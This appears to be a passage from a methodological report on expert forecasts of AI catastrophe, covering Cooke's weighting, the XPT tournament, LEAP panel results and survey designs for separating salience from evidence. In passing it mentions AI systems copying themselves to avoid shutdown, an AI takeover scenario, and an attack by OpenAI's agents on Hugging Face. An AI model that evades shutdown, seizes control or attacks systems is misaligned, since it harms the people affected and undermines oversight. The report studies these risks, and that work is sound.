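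For each seed question, an expert states three values. She should think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lowest, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest. The three values create four intervals, and over many questions the true answers should fall into them in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Cooke measures how far the actual proportions depart from these:

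D = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

where s₁ to s₄ are the proportions of true answers in each interval, p₁ to p₄ are the ideal proportions, and ln is the natural logarithm. An empty interval adds zero. The **calibration score** is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a D at least this large through bad luck alone. To find it, multiply D by twice the number of questions and look up the result in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard statistical table.

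An expert could get a good calibration score by giving such wide ranges that they tell nobody anything. Cooke therefore adds an **information score**, which rewards ranges that are narrow compared with all the plausible answers:

Information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

where r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the plausible range that the expert's four intervals cover. The organiser averages this score over the questions and multiplies it by the calibration score to get the expert's weight. Anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight.

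In the following example, three experts answer ten seed questions whose plausible answers lie between 0 and 100. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses the information score for the typical range shown for each expert as that expert's average.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0, 5, 5, 0 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.002 | 0.55 |
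| Typical range (5%, 50%, 95%) | 30, 50, 70 | 45, 50, 55 | 10, 50, 90 |
| Information | 0.55 | 1.76 | 0.04 |
| Calibration × information | 0.46 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Weight, with a cut-off of 0.05 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Expert B gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them, so she gets zero weight. Expert C's ranges contained every true answer but were so wide that they gave the organiser almost no information. If A, B and C then put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%, 30% and 10%, the plain average is 14%, while the average using Cooke's weights is about 2.3%.

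That is a large change to base on ten questions, so it matters whether the weights also work on questions not used to set them. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies. They calculated weights from 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights on calibration and information combined in 26 of the 33 studies. The advantage came from information scores, which were about twice as high as with equal weights, while calibration was somewhat worse. Robert Clemen (2008) had found no clear advantage in a smaller set of studies.

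These tests compare seed questions with other seed questions. To apply the method to AI catastrophe, an organiser has to assume that people who are good at forecasting next month's test scores are also good at judging the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute has since collected some evidence on a closely related assumption from its 2022 tournament.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

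The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters and had four stages. The forecasters first worked alone, then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later joined mixed teams where the two groups could argue with each other. In the last stage, they saw another team's reasoning. They could revise their forecasts throughout.

The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions that would soon have answers, but a forecast for 2100 can't be checked for decades. For questions about years after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted the forecasts of other experts and superforecasters and scored better the closer they got. They also offered prizes for well-argued explanations. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the recruitment notice, told applicants that they would write explanations meant to change other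 people's views.

Rose Hadshar, who analysed the AI forecasts with the institute, reports these medians:

| AI-caused event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

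People who quote the tournament often give only one group's estimate. For example, Saeri and colleagues write that its forecasters gave AI roughly a 3% chance of causing extinction this century. That is the AI experts' estimate, which is eight times the superforecasters'.

The organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI, although the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%). The superforecasters ended up giving the largest share to nuclear weapons when they were asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on these risks. They apparently saw AI as the more neglected problem.

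### Why so few people changed their minds

After four months of discussion, with payments offered for persuading others, the experts' estimate was still 12%, more than five times the superforecasters' 2.13%. If the superforecasters had given the experts' estimate a fifth of the weight and their own the rest, they would have arrived at about 4%. Each group evidently thought the other's opinion deserved much less weight than that.

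Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think participants were more likely looking for support for what they already believed than weighing the evidence impartially. They think this was especially so on distant questions, where nobody would soon embarrass participants by proving them wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. But someone who thinks the danger begins with systems far more advanced than those of 2022 would also forecast an ordinary decade followed by a dangerous one, without being biased.

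Several participants also blamed the format in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results. One had wanted video calls instead of comment threads. Another often waited more than a week for a reply, and by then had forgotten the details. His team had about a dozen members, most of them with anonymous usernames. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another commenter said that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many of the people who were supposed to do the persuading had left.

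The experts who signed up were also unusual. About 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement treats preventing AI catastrophe as one of its main priorities. Participants with such different backgrounds may have already heard the main arguments and made up their minds about them.

### A smaller group with more time

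The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people and a better format. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, calls the project an adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were "concerned" experts recommended by funders and members of the effective altruism community, and eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, they read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

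The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. But many participants said that the project's arguments had not caused their changes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Greater attention to a risk can therefore reasonably lower an expert's estimate of it, if she expects that attention to lead to better protection.

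In follow-up surveys, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap. The organisers therefore looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Even so, learning the answer would narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points on average. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, and nobody had proposed a test that strong.

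The sceptics said they would respond more to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour than to theory. The agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was arguably such a demonstration, but there appears to be no published follow-up on what those eleven people think now.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups disagreed sharply about extinction or collapse this century, but their forecasts were closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics then gave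 30% and the concerned group 40%.

The definition also excluded some outcomes that many people would call a catastrophe. It covered extinction and a permanent collapse of the world's economy or population. It did not cover AI systems seizing power but keeping the economy growing and leaving several million people alive, so a participant could think such a takeover likely and still give a low estimate.

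### Accuracy on questions that now have answers

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. As the institute explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters most of all:

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
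|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' record on AI progress does not establish that they are also right about catastrophe. Across all 38 questions, which covered other subjects too, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

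Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. This makes seed questions less useful for settling the argument. If accurate and inaccurate forecasters give much the same range of estimates for 2100, weighting them by accuracy will not systematically move the average up or down. A test on AI questions alone might be more relevant, but the four results above come from the same burst of progress in language models, so together they provide little more evidence than one surprising result would.

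The results support asking many people. The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant. Individual participants, however, failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Those rules do well in most short periods but would miss a break with the past such as an AI catastrophe.

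### The standing panel

The institute's current project, LEAP, began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who receive new questions about every month. The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and asks for written reasons along with numerical answers.

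LEAP's breadth helps with a worry about ESPAI, which probably includes too few researchers from AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute made 408 pairwise comparisons between professions' forecasts of AI progress in LEAP's first three waves and found statistically significant differences in 32, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Those waves did not cover catastrophe, so company employees and academics may still differ about it. Also, only 20 of the industry members worked at the five leading companies the institute names.

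The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people each time, so it can also see individual changes that don't show up in an average. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how important a technology AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among experts who answered both times, the average forecast rose by only 0.2 levels. But the institute reports that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

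### What a condition isolates

The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about risk. The institute described several possible levels of AI progress by 2030 and asked for the probability of catastrophe under each. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the median expert's probabilities for 2050 were 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. For 2030, they were 0.08% and 1%.

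Conditions like these separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous it would be at a given pace. Suppose two experts both accept the panel's estimates for 2050 of 5% under rapid progress and 1% under slower progress, but one gives rapid progress an 80% chance and the other 10%. If these were the only two scenarios, their overall estimates would be 4.2% and 1.4%. Those totals alone could suggest that the experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, although the gap comes entirely from their different expectations about the pace of progress.

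The panel's answers pass a rough consistency check. Its unconditional medians were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If there were only two scenarios, the rapid one would need a probability of about 24% to produce the 2030 figure and 25% to produce the 2050 figure. The check is rough because medians need not combine this way and the institute also used a moderate scenario, but numbers picked at random would be unlikely to agree this closely.

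The difference between 5% and 1% doesn't measure the effect of speeding AI up, because rapid progress would be more likely if companies were racing and governments weren't intervening, and both conditions would add to the danger at any speed. A detailed description of superhuman AI may also make disaster easier to imagine, as support theory predicts. To measure this effect, the institute would have to give some panelists a shorter description of the same scenario.

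XPT participants had answered similar questions in a survey after the tournament. Hadshar reports that, assuming artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, the superforecasters raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters remained far below the experts, so different expectations about when such AI will arrive can explain only part of the gap.

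In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a catastrophe on the same scale from any cause. With rapid progress, the median estimate was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute then divided each respondent's figure for AI by the same person's figure for all causes. The median expert attributed 67% of the total risk to AI with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. This ratio is useful because people who are pessimistic about one risk are often pessimistic about others, and doubling every estimate leaves the ratio unchanged. In the XPT, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war.

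The next wave, apparently the latest the institute has published, covered benefits under the same scenarios. It closed on 7 July, two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid.

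With figures for both the benefit and the harm, a reader can attempt a comparison. If the saving grew steadily from nothing in 2030 to 1.15 million lives a year in 2050, rapid progress would prevent about 12 million deaths from these diseases. Raising the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 5% would add at least 32 million expected deaths, since a tenth of humanity is over 800 million people. This comparison leaves out every other benefit of AI and uses medians where it should use means, so it doesn't show that rapid progress would do more harm than good.

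### Forecasting what colleagues will say

When no measurement can settle a question, the institute sometimes uses people's opinions to settle it. Reciprocal scoring in the XPT did this by scoring participants on how well they predicted each other's forecasts. Participants who expect others to try hard to be accurate have a reason to do the same, because the truth is the best guide to what the others will conclude. Hadshar says there is evidence that people who score well on this measure also forecast the near future well, but nobody knows whether they do so over decades.

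The participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts in the top fifth, the median probability given to an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters also scored better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. A high score may therefore reflect knowledge of the customary answer. If everyone has read that "10%" is the usual figure, a participant who predicts that others will say 10% will score well whether or not it is a good estimate.

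In LEAP's question about scenarios for 2030, the experts expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid-progress scenario. The institute first presented that figure as the probability of rapid progress, but readers can't infer that probability from a vote share alone.

In the eighth wave, the institute avoided the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. This is an explicit probability, although the event still depends on the panel's opinion. The institute then asked for a date, assuming this would happen, and the median was 2050. Reporters could easily turn this into "experts see a 50% chance of AGI by 2050", but an expert who gave both median answers would see only a 40% chance (80% × 50%).

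### One million deaths, fifty deaths or a tenth of humanity

In the Delphi study, experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone by late 2030. LEAP's experts gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, which is about seventy times lower. Some or all of this gap could come from differences in the panels' definitions rather than disagreement about the risk.

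LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance to a smaller harm by the end of 2050, a single event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If such an event happened, they thought there was a 25% chance it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 15% chance of such an event by 2031 and a 31% chance by 2035.

| Experts | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
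|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.35% |
| LEAP | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.3% |
| LEAP | A single AI-driven event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | 2031 | About 15% |
| Delphi, dangerous capabilities | More than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or comparable harm | Late 2030 | 21.5% |

The same LEAP panel gave an estimate about fifty times higher for the smaller event than for the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Different definitions alone could therefore produce most of the seventyfold gap. The comparison is inexact because LEAP's smaller event requires far fewer deaths than the Delphi study's top level and has a slightly later deadline.

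In other respects the Delphi threshold is easier to reach, because losses can build up over five years, while LEAP's threshold requires them to come from one event. The median LEAP expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to be $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, even if AI progress is slow. Interpolating between those years gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. If AI were responsible for 60% of that, American cybercrime would pass the $100 billion threshold without any single catastrophic event.

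The top level of the Delphi study's scale, as published by MIT FutureTech, also spans losses from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion and includes existential threats to humanity, the collapse of democracy worldwide and a global breakdown of truth and trust. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these harms may not be equivalent, and that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They describe their percentages as summaries of what experts believe, sensitive to small changes in the scale.

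The Delphi figure is also a mean, while LEAP's are medians, so a few very high answers would raise only the Delphi figure. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% on the assumption that nobody takes further measures against AI risks, while LEAP's overall forecasts allow for whatever governments and companies will do. With pragmatic mitigations, the Delphi experts' estimate fell to 12%, slightly below LEAP's figure for its smaller event.

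Definitions can't explain every gap between panels. The XPT's AI experts gave a 12% chance that more than a tenth of humanity would die by 2100. LEAP's experts gave the same event a 10% chance even assuming rapid progress, and 2% assuming slow progress. Both panels used the same threshold and deadline, so the difference must come from who answered, what they had learned between 2022 and 2026, or how the organisers put the question. The choice of experts is the first explanation to consider, because the XPT figure rests on 30 people who volunteered to spend months debating catastrophic risks.

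## Experiments and statistical models that isolate salience

Salience may partly explain why the XPT's experts gave higher estimates than LEAP's, but neither panel measured it. To find out how much salience affects experts' answers, researchers have to measure how readily each risk comes to mind, or make a risk more salient for only some of the experts.

### Four ways to measure salience

The most direct measure of salience is a free list, in which respondents write down every risk from AI they can think of before the questionnaire mentions any. The most salient risks appear on many lists and near the top. The anthropologist J. Jerome Smith (1993) combined frequency and position in one index. A risk in place r on a list of L items scores (L − r + 1) / L, a risk missing from a list scores zero, and the index is the risk's average score across all lists.

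Suppose one researcher lists cyberattacks first of four risks (a score of 1), another lists them third of five (0.6) and a third leaves them out (0). The index is the average of these scores, 0.53. The University College London survey came close to this method with an open question, but the question asked for the greatest worry, so the answers mixed salience with concern.

Response speed is a second measure of salience. John Bassili and Joseph Fletcher (1991) timed people's answers in telephone surveys, assuming that people answer faster when they have an opinion ready. Someone who has just read about cyberattacks should judge a statement about them quickly. Because some people read faster than others, the measure should compare a person's speed on one risk with the same person's speed on other risks. Carelessness or years of expertise may also produce a fast answer.

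Counts of news stories measure how much coverage people could have seen, not what they noticed. They also depend on which outlets a study includes. AI researchers may learn more from social media and colleagues than from newspapers, so a count limited to newspapers could miss most of what makes a risk salient to them.

Finally, researchers can ask people what they have seen or read. The Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* did this with a five-point scale, but only after the talk. If the talk showed people how much they didn't know, they might have rated their earlier knowledge lower than they would have before it. Worried people may also remember more of what they read, in which case their worry would increase the exposure they report.

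### Random order and split samples

A split-sample experiment like those in ESPAI can also vary the order of the questions. A random half of the respondents might name their top concerns before estimating any probabilities, and the other half afterwards. If people can't go back to change earlier answers and the same share of each half drops out, any difference between the halves beyond chance must come from the order.

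The experiment shows that order matters but does not show why. Estimating probabilities first may remind people of risks they would otherwise have left off their list of concerns. They may also want the list to look consistent with the numbers they just gave.

Question-order effects don't always replicate. Norbert Schwarz, Fritz Strack and Hans-Peter Mai (1991) found that people's satisfaction with their relationship correlated much more strongly with their life satisfaction when the relationship question came first. A large international replication (Klein and colleagues, 2018) did not find this. Survey organisers therefore can't borrow a correction from another field and have to test for order effects among AI researchers. AI Impacts already randomised the order of some questions in its 2023 survey.

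### A reminder with nothing new in it

Suppose that every researcher in a survey already knows how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A randomly chosen half reads a 100-word account of the attack that contains only facts they knew. The others read 100 words about the history of a programming language. Everyone then estimates the chance of a serious AI cyberattack. If the first group gives higher estimates, new facts can't explain the difference, because the account contained none.

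This works only if the participants already knew the facts, which is hard to check. A quiz after the text wouldn't show what they knew beforehand, because they could copy the answers from the text, and a quiz just before it would remind both groups of the attack. The organisers therefore have to give the quiz in a separate questionnaire some weeks earlier.

A change in answers could have two other explanations. Respondents may guess that the organisers consider the attack important and answer accordingly. The text may also prompt someone to work out a consequence she had never considered, so she learns something even though she already knew the facts. A change from this kind of learning should last, so the organisers need to ask again later.

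Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández (2020), in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, warn that experiments of this type use artificial materials and that their effects may not last. Short-lived effects are a drawback for political scientists who want to explain lasting opinions, but they are part of the expected result in a test for salience.

No one appears to have run an experiment that reminds AI experts of the risks without giving them new information. The Harvard talk presented arguments that were new to some of the audience, and Hoes and Gilardi's headlines may have contained information that was new to members of the public.

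### Interviews just before and just after an event

Real events make a risk far more salient than 100 words can. If one happens during a survey, researchers can compare people who answered before it with people who answered after. Muñoz and colleagues illustrate this with the terrorist attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* on 7 January 2015, during the fieldwork for the European Social Survey. People interviewed after the attack rated their satisfaction with the government 0.88 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10.

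Attributing that difference to the attack assumes that nothing else about the date affected the answers and that the later respondents were similar to the earlier ones. The second assumption was false in France, where the later respondents were younger, better educated and harder to reach. Muñoz and colleagues therefore kept only interviews within 20 days of the attack, about 300 in all, and gave more weight to earlier respondents who resembled the later ones. With these adjustments, the estimated effect was 1.07 points.

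They also recommend a test that uses a false event date. Researchers split the people who answered before the event into an earlier and a later half, and compare them. The event can't have caused a difference between these halves, so a difference suggests that opinion was already changing. Only 6 of the 44 published studies they reviewed had used this test. Another 6 had checked whether people had noticed the event, for example by testing whether more respondents named a related issue as the country's most important problem, which is a rough measure of salience.

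Surveys of AI researchers usually go out by email, and people choose when to reply. Someone who answers on the first day may differ from someone who answers after the fourth reminder. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe's *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys* (2026) advises sending invitations in daily batches in random order. The organisers can then compare people invited before an event with people invited after it, because chance decided who was in each group. Some people invited before the event will reply after it, which makes the effect look smaller but doesn't create a false effect in either direction.

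A study of a single event can also mislead. Charitopoulou and Cavalli (2023) found, in a sample of fewer than 250 people, that Italians became much more favourable to immigration after a shipwreck killed hundreds of migrants near Lampedusa in 2013. A later analysis of 15 other deadly shipwrecks, with over 100,000 survey responses, found almost no effect on average. Similarly, experts might not respond to the next attack as they did to the Hugging Face attack.

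Even a perfect comparison would measure the combined effect of the evidence the event provided, the attention it drew, and what companies and politicians said about it afterwards. To separate salience from evidence, researchers have to add something to the design.

### Control risks and fading coverage

One addition is a control risk, which the event says nothing about. Suppose that after an attack by AI agents, experts' average probability for a costly AI cyberattack rises from 20% to 27%, and their probability that AI will greatly increase inequality rises from 40% to 43%. The attack was no evidence about inequality, so the second rise may be general alarm. Subtracting it leaves a rise of 4 points for cyberattacks. (With risks of very different size it is better to compare odds, since 3 points is a huge change at 2% and a small one at 40%.)

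The remaining 4 points still combine evidence with salience, because the attack made cyberattacks in particular easier to imagine. Subtracting the change in a control risk removes only the effect of general alarm about all risks.

Muñoz and colleagues instead use controls to find out whether some other event changed people's answers. A report on AI and wages published in the same week could also have produced the 3 points. Adding a control question unrelated to AI, such as the likelihood of a major earthquake, helps distinguish the effect of such a report from a general fright, which might raise the earthquake estimate too. A report on wages would not.

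The organisers can also question the same experts one week, one month and three months after an event, count news stories throughout, and check whether the event's effect on the experts' answers fades, as it should if salience caused it. This test needs three months without new evidence, which would have been hard to find in 2026, when AI companies disclosed one incident after another.

People who answer the same question repeatedly may also remember and repeat their earlier answers. If a fifth of a panel does so, a true rise of 5 points will look like a rise of 4. Bertoli and colleagues propose a way to avoid this for events with a known date, such as a scheduled model release. They write two different questionnaires. A random half of the respondents complete the first before the event and the second after it, and the other half complete them in the opposite order, so nobody sees the same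 question twice.

This reduces precision because the comparison is now between different people. In simulations where a fifth of the panel repeated their earlier answers, the ordinary panel was more accurate with 1,000 people, and the new design was more accurate from about 3,500. LEAP's panel has fewer than 1,000 people, so LEAP should probably keep asking the same people the same questions. *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Bargsted, 2025) explores combining the before-and-after comparison with panel data for events that nobody expects.

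### Forced comparison

A respondent who rates risks one at a time can call all of them extremely worrying. In a paired comparison, she sees two risks and has to choose one. The psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced the method in 1927. It is slow for long lists. For example, the Delphi study's 24 risks make 276 pairs.

Best-worst scaling is quicker than comparing risks in pairs. The respondent sees four or five risks and picks the two extremes, such as the most and least worrying, then repeats this with other sets. Erdem and Rigby (2010), in *Using Best Worst Scaling to Investigate Perceptions of Control & Concern*, show that these two choices from a set of five reveal which risk the respondent ranks higher in seven of the ten possible pairs. With four risks, the choices reveal this for five of the six pairs.

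Millman, Rigby and Jones (2020), in *Investigating heterogeneity in food risk perceptions using Best-Worst Scaling*, used the method with 301 people, some of them food safety experts. Each saw nine sets of four kitchen habits, such as undercooking chicken, and chose the habits most and least likely to cause food poisoning. A statistical model turned these choices into a score v for each habit:

P(habit 1 is chosen as most likely) = exp(v₁) / (exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + exp(v₃) + exp(v₄))

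Applied to AI risks, the same model would predict that people choose cyberattacks from a set of four risks about half the time if cyberattacks scored 1.1 and the other three each scored 0. This is because exp(1.1) is about 3, exp(0) is 1, and 3 / (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) is 50%.

Millman and colleagues found six groups of people with different views of the risks, and experts and the public differed in how likely they were to belong to each group. An average ranking can hide such groups. If half of AI experts ranked loss of control first and half ranked it last, its average rank would be in the middle, even though no expert had placed it there.

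Best-worst scaling ranks a long list more evenly than a top-three question does. An expert who picks three of 24 risks ranks each of them above the other 21, which settles 63 pairs but gives no information about the order of those 21. Picking the highest and lowest risk in each of twelve sets of four settles up to 60 pairs, spread over the whole list. The method also uses no rating scale, so respondents can't differ in what they mean by "4 out of 5".

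Forced comparison can also show that a worry is weaker than it sounds. *Best-Worst Scaling*, by Louviere, Flynn and Marley, describes an early use of the method in 1992, in which the people surveyed turned out to have little concern about food safety.

None of this removes salience, because people can still pick a risk that was on the news that morning because it is easier to picture. Erdem and Rigby asked people to compare risks by how much they worried about them, and included swine flu, which was then a new danger. A high score for swine flu would show that people were worried about it, but not whether the headlines were the reason.

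Changing the criterion helps more. Erdem and Rigby also had people choose the risks they had the most and least control over. AI experts could likewise judge the same list of risks once by expected harm and once by worry. This would put the question missing from the Delphi study into best-worst form.

### Dividing 100% among scenarios

Comparisons rank risks but don't show how far apart their probabilities are. To measure that, researchers can ask respondents to divide 100% among several possibilities. A survey published in 2021 used this method with researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 of the 135 invited replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was the cause.

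| Scenario | Median share |
|---|---|
| One hostile superintelligent system takes over | 10–12.5% |
| Many AI systems seek influence, and people lose control | 10–12.5% |
| AI systems pursue easily measured goals instead of what people want | 10–12.5% |
| A war that AI made possible or worse | 10–12.5% |
| Deliberate misuse outside such a war | 10–12.5% |
| Anything else | 20% |

Conditioning on a catastrophe removes disagreement about how likely one is. A researcher who puts that risk at 1% and one who puts it at 50% can both give war a 12% share. Multiplying gives overall probabilities of 0.12% and 6% for a catastrophe through war. If the share for war rose after a war scare, this would therefore show that war had gained on the other scenarios, even if total alarm had also changed.

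Respondents disagreed with one another despite the similar medians. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a share of 70% or more, and 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The first scenario did not come out well ahead, even though researchers had discussed it far more than the others, which suggests that attention alone did not determine the shares. However, 69% of respondents said that they had lowered their estimate for it since they entered the field. Most of the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and because the shares must add up to 100%, some must fall when new scenarios are added. Respondents may have lowered their estimates because they learned that the alternatives were more plausible, or only because they learned that the alternatives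 existed.

The share for "anything else" may be too low, as it was in the fault-tree experiment. The organisers could test this by splitting one scenario into two for a random half of the respondents. If the two parts together received a larger share than the undivided scenario received from the other half, the list would be influencing the answers.

### A model of top concerns

Where no experiment is possible, a statistical model can compare risks that experts consider equally likely and equally severe but that received different amounts of coverage. Logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, would model the odds that an expert names a risk as a top concern:

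ln(odds) = a + b₁p + b₂s + b₃m + b₄e

Here p is the probability the expert states, in tens of percentage points, and s is the severity she states, from 1 to 5. The variable m is the number of news stories in the past month, in hundreds, and e is 1 if the risk belongs to her own field and 0 if not. The b's show how much each variable matters, and b₃ is the estimate of the salience effect.

Suppose the estimates are a = −5.30, b₁ = 0.41, b₂ = 0.69, b₃ = 0.26 and b₄ = 0.34. The starting odds are then 0.005. Each additional ten points of probability multiplies the odds by 1.5, each level of severity by 2, each hundred stories by 1.3, and working in the field by 1.4.

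| | Cyberattacks | Power centralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 20% | 20% |
| Stated severity | 4 | 4 |
| News stories in the past month | 400 | 100 |
| Expert's own field | No | No |
| Odds of naming it | 0.005 × 1.5² × 2⁴ × 1.3⁴ = 0.51 | 0.005 × 1.5² × 2⁴ × 1.3 = 0.23 |
| Chance of naming it | 34% | 19% |

The expert considers the two risks equally likely and equally bad, but she is nearly twice as likely to name the one with more coverage.

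Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so someone could try a version of this on the Delphi panel. But the experts rated only risks in their own fields, so e is always 1 wherever p and s are available. An analyst therefore can't tell how expertise affects the choice without using the specialists' average ratings for everyone else.

The effect of media coverage is harder to estimate. In a single survey of 24 risks, m has only 24 values, however many experts take part. If newspapers write more about risks that are urgent or already causing harm, and experts name those risks for the same reasons, b₃ will be too high. Repeating the survey would help, because researchers could then compare how often experts name cyberattacks in months with heavy and light coverage of them.

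### What controlling for probability hides

The model treats the stated probability as the expert's considered judgement, separate from salience, although vivid news can raise both. For example, an expert might raise her probability from 20% to 30% when coverage of cyberattacks grows from 100 stories to 400, even if the extra stories provide no new evidence.

| | Quiet month | Busy month |
|---|---|---|
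| News stories | 100 | 400 |
| Stated probability | 20% | 30% |
| Odds of naming cyberattacks | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Chance of naming cyberattacks | 19% | 44% |

Salience alone has raised her odds by a factor of 3.3. The model attributes only a factor of 2.2 (1.3³) to coverage and the remaining factor of 1.5 to her higher probability, as if she had good reason to raise it.

Leaving the stated probability out of the model doesn't solve the problem. The estimated effect of coverage would then be the full 3.3, even if the stories had contained strong evidence and she had been right to raise her estimate. If the model is otherwise correct, the salience effect is between 2.2 and 3.3, and the model can't narrow that range.

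Controlling for experts' probability estimates can distort the comparison if news coverage has changed those estimates. Muñoz and colleagues call this post-treatment bias. An expert who says 20% in a month of heavy coverage might have said 10% in a quiet month. The model compares her with people who say 20% in a quiet month, who are probably more worried by temperament and more likely to name cyberattacks regardless of coverage. This makes the effect of coverage look smaller than it is.

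Organisers can record each expert's probability before the news or reminder arrives, and randomly choose which experts receive the reminder. They can then measure the reminder's effect on probabilities and on concerns separately, without using one to correct the other.

### A complete design for AI researchers

A survey that combined these parts could use three questionnaires, four weeks apart.

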